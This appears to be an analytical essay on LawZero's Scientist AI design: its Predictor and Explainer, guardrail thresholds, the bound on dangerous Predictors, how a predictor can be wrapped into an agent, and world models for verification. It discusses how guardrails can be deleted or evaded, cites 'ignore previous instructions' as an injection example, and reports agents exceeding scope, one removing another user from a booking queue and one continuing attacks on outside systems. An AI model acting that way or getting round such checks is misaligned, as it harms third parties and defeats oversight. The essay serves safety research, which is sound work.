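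The relay example shows why it matters to sample in proportion to the score. After one engineer's assertion, the score for "X is true" is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the score for "X is false" is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Reinforcement learning that only maximised the score would learn to propose "X is false" every time, and the operator would see an overload risk of 2%. A proportional sampler proposes "X is true" 46% of the time and gives the correct risk of 10%.

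A common training rule for GFlowNets, called trajectory balance, is simple when the sampler writes text from left to right. Training adjusts a learned constant Z and the sampler's probability p of producing each explanation until Z × p equals that explanation's score. Here the solution is Z = 0.52, with p = 0.46 for "X is true" and 0.54 for "X is false". Z is the probability of the assertion, so the rule recovers both the imitator's 52% and the posterior.

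Researchers first used these methods on smaller problems. *Bayesian structure learning with generative flow networks* (Deleu et al., 2022) sampled possible causal diagrams for a dataset instead of choosing one best diagram. Even ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ diagrams without loops, too many to score individually. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu et al., 2023) then applied the approach to language models, treating the chain of reasoning between a question and its answer as the hidden variable to sample. Bengio is a co-author of both papers.

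The 2026 design builds on this line of work and describes the Explainer as a learned, amortised model, but it doesn't commit to GFlowNets or any other training rule. The new problem is harder in at least one way, because the scores come from a Predictor that is itself still learning. If the Predictor undervalues a good explanation early on, the Explainer will learn to propose it less often, and the Predictor will then get less practice at judging it. Researchers still need a way to train the two together that keeps the Explainer proposing explanations that currently score low. Bengio and colleagues list efficient, well-calibrated approximation of the posterior among their open problems.

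### How much the accuracy argument proves

Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor will be accurate given enough data and computation. They try to establish, among other properties, that it is epistemically cautious, which means that it is rarely confident when the posterior is not. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability of more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or makes the equivalent error near zero. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues.

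The proof is a few lines long because it assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior, which is most of what a sceptic would want proved. It gives no rate of convergence, so a funder can't use it to work out how much computing would bring the failure rate down to 1%. It also covers only the questions people typically ask, so the Predictor could still be overconfident about unusual ones.

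Nobody can deduce whether there will be a blackout tonight, so Bengio and colleagues apply this kind of confidence to claims about the posterior probability of harm instead. "The posterior probability of a blackout tonight is below 5%" is a mathematical claim that is definitely true or false. If the Predictor's error is at most three percentage points, the operator can accept that claim whenever the Predictor's estimate is below 2%. But the operator needs to know the size of the error, and the paper leaves measuring it to future work.

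Experiments could make up for much of what the proofs leave out, but neither the paper nor LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, reports a trained Predictor, so neither gives a model size, benchmark score or comparison with an ordinary language model. The paper cites an experiment by LawZero researchers on whether existing language models can recognise noise added to their internal activations. That experiment is relevant to whether models might notice that someone is training them, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI works.

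LawZero now has more resources to run the missing experiments. In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing power, which LawZero (2026) intends to use to train and evaluate core components at scale. Canada has promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports.

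The most informative early experiment would probably be to train two models of the same size on the same documents, one on the raw text and one on contextualised records, and compare them on questions that most people who wrote about the subject got wrong. Bengio and colleagues claim that contextualisation loses nothing that an ordinary language model needs. In principle, a user could recover next-word predictions by asking the Predictor for the probability that a given word comes next in the text. They say this should be possible with the same architectures, data and computing as ordinary language models, but they call it an engineering requirement and have not tested it.

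### Whether a predictor can do science without acting

A critic on a public forum thinks the plan is not feasible, mainly because passive observation shows correlations but not causes, and a learner has to act on the world to find the causes. Suppose lines with the new relay lose power more often. The relay may be faulty, or engineers may have fitted it to lines that were already overloaded, and any amount of passive data might be compatible with both explanations. Agents trained by reinforcement learning can try things and see what happens. The critic concludes that a laboratory that doesn't use this method will always be behind the others.

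A reader replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they say that one thing caused another. The critic answered that the order of events doesn't help much, and that a system relying on human causal language would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science.

This seems to underrate how much of human writing describes experiments. If a utility once assigned old and new relays to its lines at random, the report of that trial helps anyone who reads it to distinguish between the two explanations without running a trial themselves. Bengio and colleagues also build causal assumptions into the design. Each candidate model of the world consists of causal mechanisms, causes can't come later than their effects, and the Predictor has to learn to answer questions about interventions. They concede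 that some models will remain indistinguishable, such as one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which the reverse holds. That ambiguity is harmless, but if no trial had ever compared the relays, the Predictor would have to divide its probability between the two explanations. This would reflect the evidence but wouldn't tell the operator what to do.

The critic has a stronger argument that Scientist AI would learn more slowly than an ordinary agent. Bengio describes it as a theoretical scientist, not an experimental one, and says that people could later use it to plan experiments. The scaffold can already search databases, run simulations and execute code, and the Predictor can use the results to answer the question at hand. But the Predictor's weights will reflect what happened after deployment only if developers add it to the dataset for a later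 training run. An ordinary agent can learn from each of thousands of attempts within a single run. This difference probably matters less in medicine, where trials take years, than in software, where a test takes seconds.

The critic also doubts that anyone can construct a formal language that maps onto reality, since researchers have been trying for decades. The 2026 design uses natural-language statements instead, but their meanings can drift. Another objection is that the Predictor needs human data to learn much, and a model trained on human data can play a malicious character. Contextualisation is supposed to address this by having the Predictor explain the malicious character instead of imitating it. Without a trained model, it is hard to say whether this works.

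Even this critic would like to see one part of the plan, a language model fine-tuned to suggest what might go wrong with a user's request. This modest guardrail could be useful even if the rest of the pipeline never worked.

### What an ordinary laboratory would want

The Explainer is the part most likely to spread. Every laboratory wants models that think of better hypotheses and reason better. The training method would also be easy to repurpose, because a GFlowNet works with whatever score its developer supplies. If the score is the share of tests that a program passes, the result is a coding agent that explores several good solutions instead of repeating one. Work on the Explainer would probably benefit ordinary AI agents about as much as Scientist AI.

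A Predictor that could judge each step of an argument would be valuable to other developers, who could use its probabilities to reward their own agents for every sound step if they had access to the model or could build something similar. Bengio and colleagues forbid training the Predictor on the consequences of its answers, but that rule doesn't apply to anyone else.

Laboratories would want the labels on the data for a different reason, which is to protect agents from commands that attackers hide in web pages and emails. Contextualisation would turn the words "ignore previous instructions" into a record that somebody wrote them, which the system would have no reason to treat as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection but have not tested it. A developer might get much of the benefit by labelling only what its agents read, without rewriting the training data.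 This would make agents more useful and also safer, so few safety researchers would mind this kind of spillover.

Better calibration would probably spread to ordinary agents too, but with less effect. The benchmark correlations suggested that calibration on its own has little to do with general capability, though customers would presumably like an agent that tells them when it is unsure.

Other parts of the design have little commercial appeal. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor is never trained to act in the world or to play a conversational role, but the leading laboratories sell assistants and agents. Those laboratories already have pretrained models and would be unlikely to start again with rewritten text unless the resulting models predicted much better.

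The work on hidden facts falls in between. A laboratory that wants fewer confident falsehoods would be interested in a model that separates "X is true" from "people say X". But it can partly achieve this by training on questions with known answers, and an agent that writes software can usually check its work by running the program. Scientist AI can't rely on either method, because its users want to ask about things that nobody has checked. If LawZero wants to help its own design more than ordinary AI agents, the best use of its effort therefore seems to be research on keeping the meaning of "X is true" from drifting. It may have to do most of that research itself, since other laboratories need it much less.

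## Turning a predictor into an agent

A predictor becomes an agent when a program uses it to compare possible actions and then carries out the best one. The program can be short, and the predictor needs no further training. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool calculates which action would score highest on some measure and reports the result to a person, while an agent does the same calculation and then executes the action. Karnofsky found it reassuring that a programmer can leave out the execution step, but a programmer can also add it back.

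### The loop

To let Scientist AI's Predictor manage the overloaded power line by itself, a developer could write a program that repeats five steps:

1. Read the state of the grid and add it to the context.
2. Collect candidate actions from a fixed menu of settings, a language model or the Explainer.
3. For each candidate, query the Predictor for the probability that the line stays within its rating if the operator takes that action.
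4. Discard any candidate that adds too much risk of harm.
5. Send the best remaining candidate to the controls, record what happens and start again.

The third step needs a Predictor that can answer questions about interventions, and Bengio and colleagues already require this ability. Their guardrail relies on it to compare releasing an answer with withholding it, but the same ability also makes the Predictor easier to turn into an agent.

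The loop takes much more computation when a plan has several steps. With 10 options at each step, there are 1,000 sequences to score for three steps and a million for six. If scoring a sequence takes 500 evaluations, as in the earlier example of a harder explanation, scoring every three-step plan takes 500,000 evaluations for the goal and another 500,000 for the harm. The program can avoid most of this computation by keeping only the five best partial plans after each step, which leaves 10 + 50 + 50 = 110 sequences to score. But it may then miss a plan that starts badly and ends well, such as one that briefly puts more load on another line.

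But computers are good at this kind of search. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warned that an AI trained only to imitate people could still surpass them by searching through far more plans than a person can, as AlphaGo did with moves in Go. A loop built around the Predictor should be able to surpass people in the same way.

### What the harm threshold does

Step 4 is the guardrail. Suppose the harm to avoid is that a hospital loses power, and the guardrail blocks anything that raises the log-odds of this by 0.5 or more compared with doing nothing. The Predictor might give these answers:

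| Action | Line stays within rating | Hospital loses power | Excess log-odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40% | 0.10% | 0 |
| Reroute power | 90% | 0.12% | 0.18 |
| Cut off a district | 99% | 3% | 3.43 |

The program reroutes the power. If a user deletes step 4, the program cuts off the district, because that gives the best chance of protecting the line. The Predictor gives the same answers in both cases, and making it more honest would not prevent the cutoff. Someone who wanted the hospital to lose power could also sort the actions by the third column and choose the worst one for the hospital.

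Anyone with a copy of the whole system can delete the guardrail. A customer who only sends queries to LawZero's servers can't, but could write the agent loop on another computer and carry out the actions there. The guardrail would then have to recognise from the queries what the customer was doing. Bengio and colleagues allow it to take past queries into account, which would help, though a patient customer could spread the queries over several accounts.

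The check also covers only the harms that the designers specified. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. A guardrail against power cuts or cyberattacks on hospitals would have allowed this. Bengio and colleagues leave it to people to define harm, and concede that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

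Small risks can add up too. Suppose 20 successive actions each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1, well below the threshold, and the increases add. The total is 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and turns a risk of 1 in 1,000 into roughly 7 in 1,000. The 2026 paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole period of use. A system can exceed this limit even if every action stays below its own threshold, so developers have to check the overall limit separately.

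### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, which is that training might produce a Predictor that misjudges harm in just the way needed to bring it about. Training has random elements, such as the network's starting weights, so the same recipe could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call one dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than the limit for the whole period, compared with a system that never answers. They then prove that

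probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

All the Predictors that random starting weights could produce can be grouped into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

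The bands matter because training is supposed to change the Predictor a great deal. As the Predictor becomes more accurate, it moves into bands with lower loss, and that movement doesn't count towards C. C only measures whether training favours the dangerous Predictors over others that are equally close to the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many errors in the same direction. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 damaging replies to each of 100 healthy users to severely harm them. If 1% of Predictors in a band would make any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

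They call the 1% illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the argument for a very small R is much weaker without independence. A Predictor that failed to recognise one subtle kind of encouragement would misjudge it with every user. If one Predictor in a million had that blind spot and it was enough to cause the harm, R would be at least one in a million, far above 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They acknowledge a version of this problem in an appendix: dangerous Predictors may not be so rare if the errors they need hardly affect the loss.

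The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. That is plausible, but nobody has measured C. If C were a billion in the earlier example, the bound would be 100% and would rule nothing out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once the limit on C is assumed. They suggest testing the claim about R by searching for dangerous Predictors among models with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it, especially since the useful bands are hard to sample because randomly initialised networks almost never predict well.

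The same paper has a simpler result that doesn't depend on the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as a guardrail that used the posterior. This doesn't help much with the imperfect Predictor that people would use in practice, or with a hazard whose posterior probability is too low because the data contain too little information about it.

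### Why the bound does not cover the loop

Bengio and colleagues exclude from their theorem misuse, honest mistakes, hostile queries, groups of interacting Predictors, and agents built on top of a Predictor. LawZero wrote in its announcement of the paper that "agentic extensions are precisely the directions of current research" at LawZero, so it is already working on systems that its own theorem does not cover.

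This exclusion matters because a search can turn rare errors into likely ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 three-step plans are harmful and the guardrail wrongly passes each harmful plan 1% of the time. A user who proposes one harmful plan has a 1% chance of getting it through. But if the program checks all 1,000 plans and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one harmful plan gets through, and the program will choose it if it is also the most effective. This can happen even if the Predictor has no hidden goal. A more accurate guardrail would reduce the risk, but a longer search would raise it again.

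### Training without rewards for consequences

The assumption about C depends on consequence-invariant training. This means that the training objective, the weight updates and the choice between saved versions of the model must not favour a Predictor because of the consequences of its answers, whether actual, predicted or merely desired. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences.

The paper expresses this idea mathematically using symmetry. In one example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the published prediction influences which way it goes. Swapping up and down leaves the problem unchanged, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat the two directions alike. If it nudges the number up at +3, it must nudge it down equally at −3. It therefore can't steer the number to +5 from every position, since that would require upward nudges at both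 +3 and −3.

It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the symmetries of the problem. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. They also require only the training process to be symmetric, because an untrained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

Giving up rewards for consequences puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, because developers of ordinary agents rely heavily on such rewards. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio distinguishes three ways laboratories now use reinforcement learning. The first trains the model to write a private chain of thought that leads to correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked. The second trains it to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people. The third trains it to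 behave in ways that human raters approve of.

Consequence-invariant training clearly rules out the second and third. It is less clear whether it rules out the first, since a correct answer to a fixed mathematics problem can be rewarded without considering what the answer will do in the world. The 2026 design lets a learned component choose which tools to call if "success" means bringing the Predictor closer to the posterior, and its Explainer has to learn which explanations are useful. Scientist AI might therefore be able to use training close to the first kind. Its main disadvantage would then be in long practical tasks.

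### How much reinforcement learning adds

The best-known evidence on the value of this training concerns problems with checkable answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. It used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts.

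A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and less likely to try unusual ones.

Two replies the same year disputed this. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that a model given many attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model even with many attempts. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of problems, including logic puzzles. It then solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed at every attempt.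 Short training runs and familiar subjects may therefore partly explain Yue's finding.

Yue's result would help Scientist AI if it held generally. A developer could generate many solutions with a base model and use the Predictor to select the right one, gaining much of the benefit of training on consequences without doing that training. But pass@k only measures whether a correct attempt exists, and the Predictor would still have to recognise it. If 2% of attempts succeed, it would have to find the two or three correct answers among 128 without accepting wrong ones.

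Repeated attempts are also much less useful for agents, because some mistakes, such as deleting a customer's database, can't be undone by trying again. If a model chooses the right action 90% of the time, its chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake is about 0.5%. At 99%, it is about 61%. An improvement in reliability that looks small on a mathematics test can therefore determine whether an agent is useful. Evidence from mathematics probably understates what Scientist AI would lose by giving up agentic training, though that evidence doesn't show by how much.

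### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern argues that people will prefer agents to tools even if tools are safer. The first reason is speed. If half the time in a process is spent waiting for a person to approve each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. Human checking can also stop being useful. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, people at first contributed a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

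The second reason is that acting helps a system learn. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. Gwern extends this to choices inside an AI system, such as which parts of an input to study, how long to think and which examples to train on. There is also a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

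Bengio and colleagues answer this kind of objection by having the scaffold do all the acting, so that only the Predictor has to be honest. In an example from Lu and Bengio, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness.

This answers the argument about speed fairly well, since no person has to approve every action. It also answers part of the argument about learning. Consequence-invariant training allows a system to decide what to pay attention to or how long to think, because those decisions have no effect on the outside world. However, Bengio and colleagues say that learning from the results of its own actions during training would bring back the pressure they want to remove. Gwern's proof is still valid, but it compares what the best agent and the best tool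 could do and leaves out the chance that the agent turns out to have dangerous goals.

Keeping the judge separate from the actor can have advantages. Lu and Bengio quote the reasoning of one of OpenAI's agents before the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope, then decided to continue because other agents were doing it. It already had the information it needed to stop, and a separate guardrail could have acted on that information.

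It is harder to believe that the agency would stay in code that people can inspect. A five-step loop is easy to read but slow, and most of its skill depends on good candidate actions. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to get these actions from an untrusted agent, but then the goals are inside a neural network again and the Predictor is again a guardrail. A developer could instead train a network to propose actions that had worked before. That would be ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning, and competition would push developers towards it.

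Even an honest Predictor might encourage people to do this. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked to find the best plan must consider all its owner's resources, including the tool itself, and concludes that the best plan may be to use the tool as an agent. In the grid example, connecting the Predictor directly to the controls might well be the option most likely to prevent an overload, and the Predictor would be right to give it a high probability of working.

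### Whether a Predictor is worth stealing

The leading laboratories already have agents that predict the effects of their actions well enough to do a lot of useful work. A laboratory would gain nothing from a stolen Predictor that forecast no better than its own models. People without a laboratory can download capable models and build agents from those. For most of them, the five-step loop would be a slow and expensive way to get an agent they could already build.

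For the same reason, LawZero's first products should be of little interest to a thief. In the 2025 plan, the short-term guardrail is an existing frontier model with some additional training to generate explanatory hypotheses, so the company that built the model already has nearly all of the guardrail's capability. The long-term Predictor, trained from scratch, could be much more valuable, but only if it is better than ordinary models at something agents need.

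The most likely use of a Predictor in an agent is judging plans. Agents can already propose many actions, and a Predictor that reliably picked out the ones that would work could improve every decision in a long task. Someone who stole the Predictor could attach it to an existing agent without the guardrail. *llms as a planning overhang* makes a similar point about language models, arguing that tools that plan well may be fairly harmless by themselves but "provide an accelerant for when agentic-AIs do arrive". Agents have since arrived, so they would benefit immediately.

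The danger therefore grows as the project succeeds, because accurate forecasts of an action's effects are as useful to an agent as to a guardrail.

A developer might be able to use a predictor to train an agent without stealing the predictor's weights. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a safe, general, non-agentic AI could generate artificial training data for narrower systems. A customer with enough access could generate training data for an agent in the same way, for example by having it practise on the AI's predictions of how thousands of power grids would behave.

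## World models for predicting the effects of an AI's actions

An agent can practise on a world model's predictions of how a power grid would behave, and a verifier can use the same kind of predictions to decide whether to let the agent act. The two need different world models, because the agent has to find a plan that usually works, while the verifier has to rule out every unacceptable result of that plan, including rare ones.

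Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier's world model to cover every effect that matters to the safety specification. Its builders also have to state where its assumptions might fail, so that people can audit the model or software can monitor it while the system runs. The model doesn't have to be complete or exact. For example, a model of a power grid can ignore the colour of the pylons and give a range for a line's temperature instead of a single figure. But if the specification requires a hospital to keep its power, the model has to include the hospital's supply.

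The framework sorts world models into six levels, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Example for a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so any assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A language model suggests settings that look right |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts line loads and gives no reasons |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans wrote | The system proposes many models of the grid and gives the standard engineering one a reasonable weight |
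| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers have checked every equation |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Each line's true temperature provably stays within the predicted range |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | The controller provably never sends a forbidden command, whatever the grid does |

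Level 5 is the safest, but it covers little of what a grid operator wants. Without a world model, people can only specify which outputs are acceptable for each input. They could prove that the controller never sends a forbidden command, but not that the lights stay on. One system can mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

### Four ways to build a world model

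Engineers already build world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For the grid, they would start from equipment data, measurements and the equations of power flow. They would choose which quantities to track, write down how each setting changes them, fit the constants to past records and state when the equations hold. Another engineer could then check the resulting equations. This requires no AI, but it takes a lot of skilled labour and may be impossible for a system that deals directly with the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-built models at level 4 or 5, but level 3 seems a better fit, because epidemiologists, for example, build their simulators by hand and nobody has derived those simulators from physics.

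A language model could do much of this work by writing a probabilistic program, or code that includes random choices. The developer would give the model manuals, incident reports and sensor records, and the model would write a program that simulates one evening on the grid, drawing the weather, demand and any equipment faults at random. Running the program 10,000 times would give an estimate of how often a line overloads. The developer could compare that estimate with records the model had not seen, ask for corrections and pass the code to experts for an audit. This work requires understanding technical documents and writing correct code, which frontier laboratories already train their models to do. The program would be at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on the audit.

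The main difficulty is accuracy, because a program can look sensible and still be badly wrong. Suppose two neighbouring power lines each overload on 5% of evenings, and the program draws the temperature separately for each. It would predict that both overload on 0.25% of evenings. But the same hot weather affects both lines, so the true figure could be as high as 5%, twenty times the prediction. An engineer who reads the code has a good chance of spotting this mistake, which would be much harder to find inside a neural network.

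A third approach learns theories from data. Ordinary machine learning usually produces one explanation, which can give confident but wrong predictions in situations the data don't cover. Bayesian learning keeps many theories and weights each by its posterior probability. Suppose one theory of the grid has a posterior probability of 98% and puts the risk that tonight's plan causes a blackout at 0.01%, while another has a posterior probability of 2% and puts the risk at 5%. The weighted average is about 0.11%, eleven times the first theory's estimate.

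Developers have to approximate this calculation, as Scientist AI's Predictor is meant to do. Another method, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a population of candidate theories written as programs. As new observations arrive, it drops the programs that fit badly and copies and varies those that fit well. More computing power improves the approximation. Dalrymple and colleagues place the result at level 2, or at level 4 if it passes further checks.

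The most ambitious approach starts from the laws of physics and a detailed description of the equipment. Researchers write a simpler model and prove that it allows everything the detailed physics allows. For example, if the simpler model limits a conductor's temperature to between 60 °C and 80 °C, the physics must never take it outside that range. Researchers can then combine proven models of materials into models of conductors, and those into a model of a line. Producing the resulting level 4 model and its proof would take immense computation and far more theorem proving than people could do by hand.

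### How accurate the model has to be

Small errors add up quickly under the framework's bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps. A guarantee over 1,000 steps holds with a probability of about 37% if ε is 0.001, and about 99% if ε is 0.00001. At one control step a minute, 1,000 steps take less than 17 hours.

To reach 99% over a whole year, ε has to be below about one in 52 million, which testing on a single grid could hardly confirm. If a model makes no mistakes in N independent trials, a statistician can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/N. Confirming an ε of 0.00001 would therefore take 300,000 steps without a mistake, or about seven months. Confirming one in 52 million would take almost 300 years, and the grid would change long before then.

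Even without learning anything new about the grid, the modellers can make ε smaller by having the model predict wider ranges. A prediction that a line will be at exactly 71 °C will nearly always be wrong, but widening it to between 50 °C and 90 °C may mean it is almost never wrong. However, the verifier will then approve only plans that are safe at 90 °C, so the line will usually carry less power than it could.

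### Modelling people

Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They therefore propose that modellers specify a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them.

A larger set makes the system less useful. Suppose a 250 MW line serves 100,000 households, each of which can draw up to 5 kW. Demand usually peaks at about 150 MW in the evening, but it would reach 500 MW if every household drew its maximum. If the set includes that possibility, the verifier can't approve any plan that relies on this line alone. If the modellers instead assume that total demand never exceeds 250 MW, the line is sufficient, with 40% of its capacity idle on a typical evening. But that assumption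 is a prediction about people, and it could be wrong if a cheap night tariff made every car charger start at once.

This approach does have an advantage against attackers. A forecast based on past demand would give almost no probability to thousands of heaters switching on together, because that has never happened. But a hacker could make it happen, and a plan that is safe for every behaviour in a large enough set would still be safe.

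Much more is lost when the AI system's job is to influence people. If a pupil might respond to a lesson in any way, nobody can prove that an AI tutor will teach the pupil anything. The only provable guarantees would be ones that don't depend on the pupil, such as that the tutor never reveals another child's marks.

Tegmark and Omohundro are more optimistic and claim that people can model social systems precisely as formal systems. However, their own example mostly avoids modelling social systems. To stop terrorists from releasing a virus, they would have DNA synthesisers and drones operate only with a proof of safety, so nobody would need to predict what the terrorists will do. Somebody would still need a biological model of which DNA is dangerous.

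### The world models industry builds

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that a model only has to capture what its purpose requires. Companies mostly build world models to train agents, control robots or entertain people, so these models can leave out many things that a safety guarantee would need.

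*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest world model on 27 October. A user describes a scene in words, and Genie 4 generates a realistic world that the user can explore and change while it runs. A scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as with Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that developers can rehearse a task before a real robot tries it. The article also reports that details can drift in longer simulations. Two minutes may be enough to rehearse picking up a cup, but it covers only two control steps on the grid.

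*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model from Meta that predicts a compressed numerical description of the next video frame instead of generating the video itself. To control a robot arm, the software starts with a picture of the goal and samples many sequences of actions. It keeps the sequences whose predicted results are closest to the goal, refines them, carries out the first action and starts again. After general training on video, the model learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In two laboratories that it had never seen, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate human operators, succeeded in 15% and 10% of attempts at the same tasks. These figures come from only 20 attempts each, and the robot received pictures of intermediate goals. Planning each action took 16 seconds,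 compared with four minutes for Cosmos, a model that generates video.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, then tested how size affects such models by training versions with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. As they used more computing power, prediction error fell predictably and the robots succeeded more often at planned tasks. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. This is strong evidence of spillover, because the robots became more capable as the predictions improved. The researchers also released the trained models and the code.

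*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system in which the world model itself becomes the agent. The researchers first trained a network to predict what happens next in 2,541 hours of recordings of the video game Minecraft. They then trained the same network to choose actions, and finally improved its choices by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, without letting it play the real game. Dreamer 4 found diamonds, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes. No earlier agent had done this from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model that had much more pretraining.

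Hafner and colleagues also tested the effect of the world model without reinforcement learning, by training agents only to imitate human players. Agents that started from the world model still did better than those that started from Gemma 3, so learning to predict video had taught the network things useful for acting. The world model also needed few action labels. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video included the players' actions, it achieved 85% of the possible improvement on one measure of prediction quality and 100% on another.

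But the same models can fail badly in unfamiliar situations. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports these success rates for a planner that uses a world model and for a vision-language-action model, which goes directly from images and instructions to movements:

| | 13 training tasks | 4 close variants | 4 tasks with new objects or motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model planner | 82.3% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
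| Vision-language-action model | 79.2% | 25.0% | 2.5% |

The planner also received intermediate goals from an expert's solution, so the comparison is unfair. Even with that help, it nearly always failed on new objects and motions. A verifier that relied on such a model would be least reliable when something unprecedented happened on the grid, which is when the operator would most need it.

None of these systems could serve as the world model for a guarantee without a lot more work. RoboJEPA describes each small patch of an image with 1,664 numbers, and nobody can express "keep the arm a metre away from people" in those numbers without training another network to interpret them. Such models belong at level 1. They are still attracting a lot of money. AMD bought the world-model company World Labs for $8.2 billion, according to The Indian Express, and Genie 4 became available to Google's AI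 Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

### Whether capable agents already contain world models

Many agents are built without a separate world model but may learn one anyway. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

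Suppose that opening a switch trips a relay with unknown probability p. An observer asks the agent to open the switch 100 times and achieve either of two goals, that the relay trips at most 30 times or that it trips more than 30 times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent will choose the likelier one, so its choice shows whether p is above or below about 0.3. By varying the threshold of 30 and noting where the choice flips, the observer can estimate p without looking inside the agent.

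The error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

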